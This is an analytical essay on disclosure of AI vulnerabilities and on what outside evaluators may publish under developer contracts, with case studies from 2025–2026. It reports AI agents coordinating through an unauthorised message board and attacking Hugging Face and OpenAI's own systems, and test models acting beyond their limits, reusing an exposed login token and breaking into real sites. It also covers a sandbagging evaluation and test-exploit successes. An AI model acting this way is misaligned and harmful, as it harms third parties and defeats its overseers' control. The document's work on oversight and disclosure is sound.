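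This arrangement depends on those bodies keeping the method secret and being willing to contradict a developer. It also gives an established laboratory's claim more weight than a student's, because the laboratory is more likely to find an official body to test it.

Sometimes she can safely publish the method too. The draft severity scale that Anthropic is preparing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others could help her judge when. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many different harmful tasks it unlocks, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. For example, she can publish wording that is already all over the internet, because withholding it from a report would protect nobody.

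The scores could differ between the three developers. If Cedar's old model is much weaker than Alder's, breaking its safeguards may give an attacker nothing he couldn't get from a search engine. Someone with the weights can usually retrain the model to stop refusing requests, so a skilled attacker wouldn't need the researcher's method. The permanent exposure of Cedar's model may therefore matter less than it first appears, and the strongest reason for keeping the method private could be that Birch is able to fix its model but won't.

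Fixing the model does less to make publication safe when its answer describes how to make a disease spread more easily instead of how to attack a network. Details of the payroll software flaw lose most of their value to thieves once every employer has installed the patch, but a biological method works as well after the developer fixes its model as before. The answer can therefore be more dangerous than the prompt that produced it, and the researcher shouldn't publish it as proof of the flaw, even after 90 days and a perfect fix.

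Evaluators who look for undeclared dangerous capabilities have the same problem with their tests, which may consist of detailed questions and answers about making weapons. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada recommends that evaluators describe how they built and validated such a test, possibly with harmless examples, but withhold the questions and answers. The result may still be urgent. A network owner who learns that a model can break into companies unaided can use that warning without seeing any of the test.

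The doubled drug dose needs no such division, because the finder can safely tell doctors everything at once.

### Proposals for adapting disclosure

CERT/CC has been considering how to handle AI flaws for several years. The Software Engineering Institute's *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* (2021) explores what would happen if machine learning flaws received CVE numbers, as software flaws do. CERT/CC's *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response* began as a list of problems with internet-connected devices, and CERT/CC later recognised that many of them also applied to AI.

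Its current approach is to connect AI reports to the system it already uses for software. In July 2026 researchers from several universities released FLARE-AI, a website where anyone can report an AI flaw on a standard form and choose who receives the report. One option is CERT/CC, whose staff can look for the same weakness in other products, arrange disclosure with the affected companies and issue a CVE number. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* quotes Lauren McIlvenny, an adviser to the project, saying that people who report a problem are "not looking across all the vendors" that might share it.

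This would help the researcher in the example reach Alder, Birch, Cedar and any other affected developer through one report. But it wouldn't establish what counts as a fix. A CVE entry normally lists the affected versions of a product, and it is unclear how an entry should describe a method that worked in 40 of 100 attempts before a filter was added and in one of 100 afterwards.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cybersecurity agency, and the AI Security Institute made a related proposal in *From bugs to bypasses* in September 2025. They suggested that developers run dedicated programmes for what they call safeguard bypasses. Some programmes would pay finders, while others would only accept reports. Professional Security says the proposal drew on the NCSC's existing advice about software flaws and the institute's experience of judging a competition to break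 AI systems.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the two bodies wanted each programme to have a clear definition of a successful bypass and reports that staff could easily track and reproduce. They advised developers to deal with weaknesses they had found themselves before inviting outsiders. They warned that sorting reports could take a lot of work, and that having a programme doesn't automatically make a model safer. They left open how public the programmes should be, how to judge severity without knowing where a model is in use, and how developers should cooperate on attacks that work on several models. Alder, Birch and Cedar would disagree on these questions.

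Barton-Cooper and Gleave answer some of them by proposing an independent clearinghouse. It would receive reports all year, grade them by a common standard, and tell every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. The finder would keep quiet for a limited period, then could describe her work in general terms but withhold full prompts and harmful outputs. The clearinghouse would also publish how long each developer took to fix flaws in its models. Developers would need to pay for the rewards, so Birch would be helping to fund the publication of its own delays. FLARE-AI also depends on developers choosing to respond.

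*Position: Mind the Gap* (2024) argues that adapting software's disclosure procedures for AI is "doomed to fail", partly because nobody has settled who owns a vulnerability in a model. The ChatGPT case is a counterexample, since the researchers needed little more than an ordinary 90-day deadline, but one company was responsible for that flaw and could block the attack. If the researcher's report goes to Birch, Cedar and a dozen companies that have built products on Cedar's weights, each can plausibly say that the repair is somebody else's job. Giving them all the same deadline would not settle which of them should act.

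## What evaluators accept in return for access to AI models

A researcher who finds a jailbreak in a model that anyone can use doesn't need the developer's permission to write about it, although she may have broken the terms of her account. An evaluator who wants to test a model before its release, or read the developer's internal records, needs the developer's consent. She sees much more than the outsider does, but the developer will usually ask her to sign a nondisclosure agreement and to submit her report before she publishes it, which leaves her less free to describe what she sees.

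METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do without human help, evaluates models both independently and in partnership with their developers. It lists its early 2025 evaluations of DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as having "no company involvement", and those of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 as partnerships. It takes no payment for either kind. DeepSeek had released the weights of V3 and R1, so METR could have run them without asking anyone. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private, so an outsider can test those models only through the finished products.

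### What the finished product hides

If a finished AI product refuses to explain how to make a virus more dangerous, an outsider can't tell whether the model is unable to answer or its safeguards are blocking the answer. If the model can answer, someone who later jailbreaks or steals it could get that information. OpenAI has therefore let some evaluators test models with and without their safeguards, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

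Users also seldom see a model's full chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming against the people who run them, read that reasoning when it checked GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), Apollo told the model in effect that a high score might lead OpenAI to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. GPT-5.5 still answered correctly, but in 52% of these samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it had recognised the test, compared with none in the control samples. An outsider would have seen only the correct answers and been more reassured than Apollo was.

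For its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final model, its raw chain of thought, and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. OpenAI also answered questions about its main safety claims.

Developers have good reason to be careful with access like this. Someone could break into an evaluator's computers and steal an unreleased model's outputs or the means of using it. METR sorts what it learns into six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which limits information to certain people within the organisation. Even so, it has had break-ins, including two that it disclosed in August 2026. In one of these, in March, attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models. METR believes that the attackers obtained nothing sensitive in either incident.

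Although the risk of theft justifies strict rules about passwords, weights and raw data, it doesn't by itself justify letting the developer decide whether the results are made public.

### What OpenAI's contracts let evaluators publish

Most developers don't publish their agreements with evaluators, but in November 2025 OpenAI released what it called illustrative excerpts from its own. One clause allows evaluators to publish research based on their work if the use isn't commercial, they reveal no confidential information, and OpenAI approves the publication in writing beforehand.

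OpenAI's broad definition of confidential information includes the outputs of any model not yet publicly available when the evaluator proposes to publish, and anything she discovers by using that model. It also includes the terms of the agreement, so she can't disclose them without OpenAI's permission.

Suppose an evaluator working under these terms finds in March that an unreleased model can take over a company's network unaided. If OpenAI releases the model in June, she can ask for approval to publish, and her results would no longer reveal anything about a non-public model. If OpenAI keeps the model for its own staff, her results stay confidential for as long as it does, unless she gets an exception. A model kept inside the company is less dangerous to the public, but one that can break into networks might also escape from the company's network.

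Another excerpt, apparently from an agreement with academic researchers, has looser terms. Most confidentiality obligations last two years, although trade secrets stay protected for as long as they remain secret. Researchers can also publish non-commercial results from the released version of a model without approval. This permission doesn't cover results from earlier versions, so a researcher who found a flaw before release would have to reproduce it on the released version to publish without approval. That may be impossible if the finding depended on removing the safeguards or reading the chain of thought.

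A right of review lets a developer remove confidential details from a report before publication, while a veto lets it stop the report altogether. OpenAI describes its practice as review, saying that it checks reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy. But the clause about written approval gives it a veto, because the excerpts contain no grounds on which OpenAI must approve a report and no deadline for its reply, so an evaluator who has waited a year still has no right under them to publish without one.

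OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors and says that payment never depends on the results. Some assessors decline the money, which removes one reason to please OpenAI, but they still need its permission to test the next model.

### From private trials to published reviews

Evaluators used to have even less freedom. When METR worked on early versions of GPT-4 and Claude, its nondisclosure agreements gave it neither the right nor the responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* calls these projects informal pilots or research collaborations and warns readers not to describe them as audits.

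METR now publishes many of its results with a notice about the conditions it worked under. In its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR said that it had worked under a standard nondisclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required review and approval of the post. The June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol carries the same notice.

OpenAI's review of METR's GPT-5 report seems to have removed fairly little. Replying to a reader, METR's Lucas Sato listed the redactions: details and wording from an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report METR had sent to OpenAI. He said none of them affected METR's conclusions or tone, and he thought the company's review was reasonable for a public report that METR didn't intend as robust oversight. That is a fair defence of METR's work, but it also means readers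 shouldn't treat the report as an audit.

METR's work with Anthropic was different because Anthropic wrote the main report and METR reviewed it. In early 2026 Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of its report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. METR published a review that summarised Anthropic's argument and what the company had removed from the public version. Readers still couldn't see the missing passages, but they could read METR's opinion, which was based on the full report.

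Anthropic later changed another report, on the risk from models that automate research, after METR had reviewed part of it. In May 2026 METR published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on how they differed. This arrangement would make it hard for a company to revise its claims quietly.

OpenAI's list of reports that evaluators published after its review also includes Apollo's report on o1 and a report on GPT-5 by Irregular, a commercial security company. Apollo's finding about GPT-5.5 became public even though it complicated a good result, so approval hasn't prevented evaluators from publishing awkward findings.

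A developer's power to refuse publication could still have blocked some reports that the public doesn't know about. METR's confidentiality policy covers its relationships with developers as well as their secrets, so even the existence of an evaluation may be confidential. An outsider who sees no report on a model can't tell whether nobody tested it, the evaluator chose not to publish, or the developer refused to allow publication. Payroll vendors benefit from the same uncertainty when a penetration test finds serious flaws and they don't release the results.

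### Six days inside OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents, programs in which a model carries out a long task by itself. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them began communicating through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let outsiders investigate.

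Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe their terms unusually fully in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They report spending six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra worked for METR, and Greenblatt worked for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, to analyse the records.

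OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including what the agents had done, how they had reasoned and whether they had tried to conceal it. The scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and repairs were adequate. OpenAI also chose the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and their compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July, but the investigation covered neither.

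A client can get a clean penetration-test report by narrowing the scope of the test. In this case the report was far from clean, and it lists the exclusions, so readers can see what the test didn't cover.

Access improved during the investigation. OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators described the gaps in their drafts, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler and broader search. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. The investigators said the later material substantially deepened their understanding, which suggests that a report written after the first visit would have been much weaker.

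The investigators at OpenAI didn't get all the access METR thinks such investigators need. According to The Decoder, METR wants them to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. They couldn't run the internal model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model. Training was also outside the scope of their investigation.

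OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators' private version for OpenAI included more than 100 extracts from the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to thirty. The investigators paraphrased others in curly brackets. They also had prior permission to outline the terms and to say whether important information was missing. Their opening statement says that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

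The same arrangement would improve almost any confidential assessment. The developer makes the final decision about which secrets to withhold, but can't pretend that nothing is missing.

The investigators also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after hearing OpenAI's comments. They admit that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents affected some of their drafting and editing decisions. They stand by their substantive claims, but readers can't identify softened sentences the way they can identify bracketed redactions. Lawyers had the penetration testers tone down their findings, whereas these investigators restrained themselves because they would need OpenAI's cooperation again.

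The table sets out what is public about control of these evaluators' reports on OpenAI's models.

| Evaluator | What is public | What is not public |
|---|---|---|
| METR, ordinary evaluations | OpenAI must review and approve the post | The full agreement and any time limit on the review |
| METR and Redwood Research, Hugging Face investigation | OpenAI can remove non-public information; the investigators can outline the terms and say whether important material is missing | The full agreement |
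| Apollo Research | OpenAI reviewed the o1 report for confidentiality and accuracy | The contract and any time limit |
| Irregular | OpenAI reviewed the GPT-5 report for confidentiality and accuracy | The contract and any time limit |
| AI Security Institute | It published its own account of a test incident in 2026 | Its agreement with OpenAI, including any right of review |

### How long the public waited

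Several evaluations in 2026 went wrong in ways that affected people who weren't involved. These cases show how quickly companies and testers can publish when they want to or have to.

On 25 July the AI Security Institute began a test in which models had to break into simulated networks. It gave them access to the real internet to download tools. On 28 July it noticed unusual data transfers and contained the activity within about an hour. The models had taken 19 actions beyond the test's limits. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of them, and another company's models took the rest. In one of its two actions, GPT-5.6 Sol reused a login token that another agent had left exposed online. The institute told OpenAI on 3 August, and OpenAI (2026) published its account the next day, with a link to the institute's.

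Irregular had told OpenAI about a separate incident on 29 July. It had meant to run its test without internet access but set it up wrongly, and the target's made-up name happened to match a real website. A model broke into the real site and used login details it found there. OpenAI also disclosed this incident on 4 August.

Google took much longer to confirm that its Gemini model had got into three companies' systems during a contractor's test in May. The Indian Express reported in September 2026 that Google had confirmed this after an earlier press report.

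| Event | When it happened | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute test | 25 to 28 July | By 4 August |
| Irregular test | Reported to OpenAI on 29 July | 4 August |
| Hugging Face attack | Mostly 11 to 13 July | July; METR's findings followed on 26 August |
| Gemini contractor's test | May | September |

Four cases can't establish what makes disclosure fast. The institute is a government body that had already stopped the activity, so OpenAI gained little from a delay. Hugging Face was a victim with its own account to give. METR's report took 28 days from the agreement to publication, and the investigators used much of that time to obtain better data. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI published its own report on the same day but had still not disclosed some matters. OpenAI had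 reviewed the investigators' report and drawn partly on their work for its own. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, so only OpenAI could compare the two accounts beforehand.

The Gemini case is harder to judge because the contractor's terms aren't public. Outsiders can't tell whether the contractor was required to stay silent or chose to, or when it told Google. The dates show only that the public waited more than three months and that Google did not confirm the incident until a journalist had written about it.

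Once the testers had disconnected the models, there would have been little security reason to embargo news of any of these events. If a model breaks into a real website, the owner needs to know within hours. The public can wait for the results of an investigation, but a company doesn't need three months to announce that an incident occurred and that details will follow.

### What the standards leave to the developer

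Evaluators and developers have begun to write down how outside evaluations should work, but they have said much more about methods than about who may publish the findings.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members include the largest AI developers, describes three uses for outside assessors: checking the developer's own tests, running independent ones and adding expertise that the developer lacks. It expects assessors to keep to confidentiality agreements and developers to provide only the minimum information an assessment needs. Developers also choose when to bring in assessors and how much to let them test. The Forum's list of remaining work includes protocols for sharing findings while protecting commercial secrets. It sets no rule for cases where the assessor wants to publish and the developer doesn't.

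OpenAI's May 2026 guidance is much more exact about what a good report contains. The evaluator should explain what claim the test supports, which version of the model she tested, what tools and computing budget it had, and how she checked for misleading results. In one of OpenAI's examples, METR first measured GPT-5.4's time horizon, roughly the length of task (in human working time) that the model can complete, at about 13 hours. The figure fell to about 6 hours when METR excluded successes that came from exploiting flaws in the tests.

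But OpenAI asks for these details "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns", and the guidance doesn't specify who decides whether a concern is justified. A detail can be a trade secret and also be necessary for interpreting the result. For example, the AI Security Institute found that giving models ten times the budget improved their performance on simulated attacks by up to 59%. If a developer kept the budget confidential, readers might mistake a score from the smaller budget for the model's limit.

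Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, go further than either document. They complain that developers grant access through one-off contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see, and that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. They want auditors to have deep access to models, internal records and staff, under standard terms that would stop a company from shopping around for a friendly auditor. The company could correct factual errors in the report but could not unduly influence its conclusions. Its board, its executives and in some cases a regulator would receive the full report, and the public would get a summary or a redacted version.

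The 2026 proposal's many contributors include staff from METR, Apollo and other evaluators, so it partly reflects what evaluators want for themselves. But its description of current practice is hard to dispute, since OpenAI's excerpts match it closely. Brundage and colleagues also accept that developers have legitimate secrets and don't ask for full publication.

Evaluators could improve their terms by acting together. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR helped launch the AI Evaluator Forum, whose standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. A single evaluator who insists on the right to publish may lose the work to one who doesn't. If most of the capable evaluators refuse to go below the same minimum, a developer can't avoid it as easily, though it can still choose not to invite any outside evaluators.

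A time limit on the right of review would be a modest improvement. The developer could have, say, 30 days to mark confidential passages. The evaluator would then publish the report without them and state whether anything important was missing. This would protect the secrets that OpenAI removed from the Hugging Face report and prevent a developer from stopping a report by not answering.

### Deadlines for others, permission for themselves

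When AI developers find flaws in other people's software, they claim disclosure rights that they deny to people who find flaws in theirs. Under its rules for 2027, Anthropic will normally publish a serious flaw in someone else's product 30 days after reporting it. A researcher who reports a flaw in Anthropic's own systems through its HackerOne bounty has to wait for the company's written permission. The bounty's terms, posted in May 2026, ask her not to reveal even that the flaw exists until then.

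Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish and only wants to coordinate the timing. It promises to acknowledge a report within three business days and to do its best to finish its investigation promptly, but it sets no date by which it must allow publication. HackerOne's rule allowing publication after 180 days probably wouldn't help, because a programme's own policy overrides the rule.

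Anthropic sets a disclosure deadline for the maintainers who receive its own reports, even though they could argue that they know their software better than an outsider does and can judge when publication is safe. Anthropic could make the same argument about its own systems, but it should often need less time than the maintainers do because it runs Claude on its own servers.

OpenAI keeps the right to publish flaws in other companies' software when it sees a public interest in doing so, but the excerpts from its contracts give evaluators no matching right. Evaluators have to ask OpenAI for permission to publish what a model can do, even if they believe the public urgently needs to know.

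Anthropic's bounty terms have one generous provision, which leaves researchers free to report similar flaws in other organisations' products. The company says it will never try to restrict this. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* had earlier called for AI developers to tell one another about significant risks and ways to reduce them, and described a pilot with other laboratories. Such an exchange would help when one jailbreak works on several companies' models, but it wouldn't inform the people who use those models, who depend on the developers to act on what they hear.

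The bounty covers Anthropic's code and infrastructure. Like those of many AI vendors, it excludes jailbreaks, harmful answers and hallucinations, but researchers can report these to a separate email address. Anthropic's safe harbour protects research that follows the bounty's rules, so it is unclear whether it protects somebody who reports a jailbreak by email. Anthropic alone decides whether a researcher acted in good faith, and it requires reports to be "unconditional" and free of threats. A researcher who wrote that she would publish in 90 days, as Project Zero does, might reasonably wonder whether Anthropic would count that deadline as a condition.

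### Testing without the developer's permission

Outside evaluators who sign no evaluation contract usually still accept the terms of an ordinary account. Those terms commonly forbid users to bypass a model's safeguards, but testing the safeguards properly requires trying to bypass them. Developers rarely need to sue because they can suspend the account, which ends the research and may cut the researcher off from a tool she uses for other work.

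Someone who wants instructions for a nerve agent and someone testing whether the model will provide them can send the same request, so a developer can't tell them apart by the request alone. If the developer exempted researchers from its rules, attackers would claim to be researchers. The developer could approve researchers in advance, but that would let it choose its own critics.

Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports that researchers and lawyers at an online workshop in October 2024 argued for safe harbours to protect outside testers of AI. Deb Raji, who has audited AI systems, said that auditors lacked protection against retaliation. Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind, one of the researchers who extracted ChatGPT's training data, used to be a penetration tester. He said that penetration testers had rules about whom to tell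 about flaws and when, but that when he found flaws in AI systems, he more or less wrote a paper and put it online.

Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council, a group that lobbies on security research, pointed out that legal protections for testing software cover security flaws but don't clearly cover research into bias, discrimination or harmful output. The US Justice Department's policy on good-faith hacking has this gap because it is about security research. A researcher who shows that a hospital's model doubles drug doses may help patients more than one who finds a bug in its login page, but she has a weaker claim to protection under the policy.

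American copyright law forbids bypassing the technical locks on copyrighted works, including software, but the US Copyright Office considers exemptions every three years. Security researchers already have one. Supporters of AI research asked for another to cover testing for bias and other harmful behaviour. In 2024 the office refused to recommend it, reasoning that the researchers' problems came mainly from developers' terms and the threat of losing their accounts, which an exemption wouldn't remove.

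If the office was right, the exemption would have done little for most researchers, so refusing it did them little harm. In that case, only the developers or a new law can give them what they need. Brundage and colleagues propose targeted safe harbours for good-faith research and auditing, but only for people who follow established good practice, so that the protection doesn't excuse carelessness. A student with an ordinary account might find those conditions harder to meet than METR would.

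### Embedded evaluators and compulsory audits

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. An embedded evaluator could notice a problem months before a model's release and wouldn't have to rely on the records the company thought to send. The Hugging Face investigators learned much more from their second and third visits than from their first, which is some evidence that time inside a company is useful.

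A promise of access doesn't give an evaluator the right to publish. That right depends on the terms of her appointment, including whether the company can remove her and who decides what is confidential. Working beside a company's staff every day may also make her more reluctant to embarrass them. METR's investigators felt some of that pressure after six days.

Illinois SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. Compulsory audits take away the developer's option to invite no evaluators, which is its strongest bargaining advantage with them today. But they don't necessarily inform outsiders. European banks also face compulsory penetration tests, and their customers normally don't see the results. What the public learns from an AI audit will depend on who receives the full report, who writes any public version, and whether the auditor can object if the company removes too much.

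Yearly audits are also likely to lag behind changes to the models. Brundage and colleagues warn that accurate audit conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as the developer changes the model or the software around it. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds and to withdraw it automatically when those conditions change. Without such a rule, a developer audited once a year could keep citing a good report from January after replacing the model in March.
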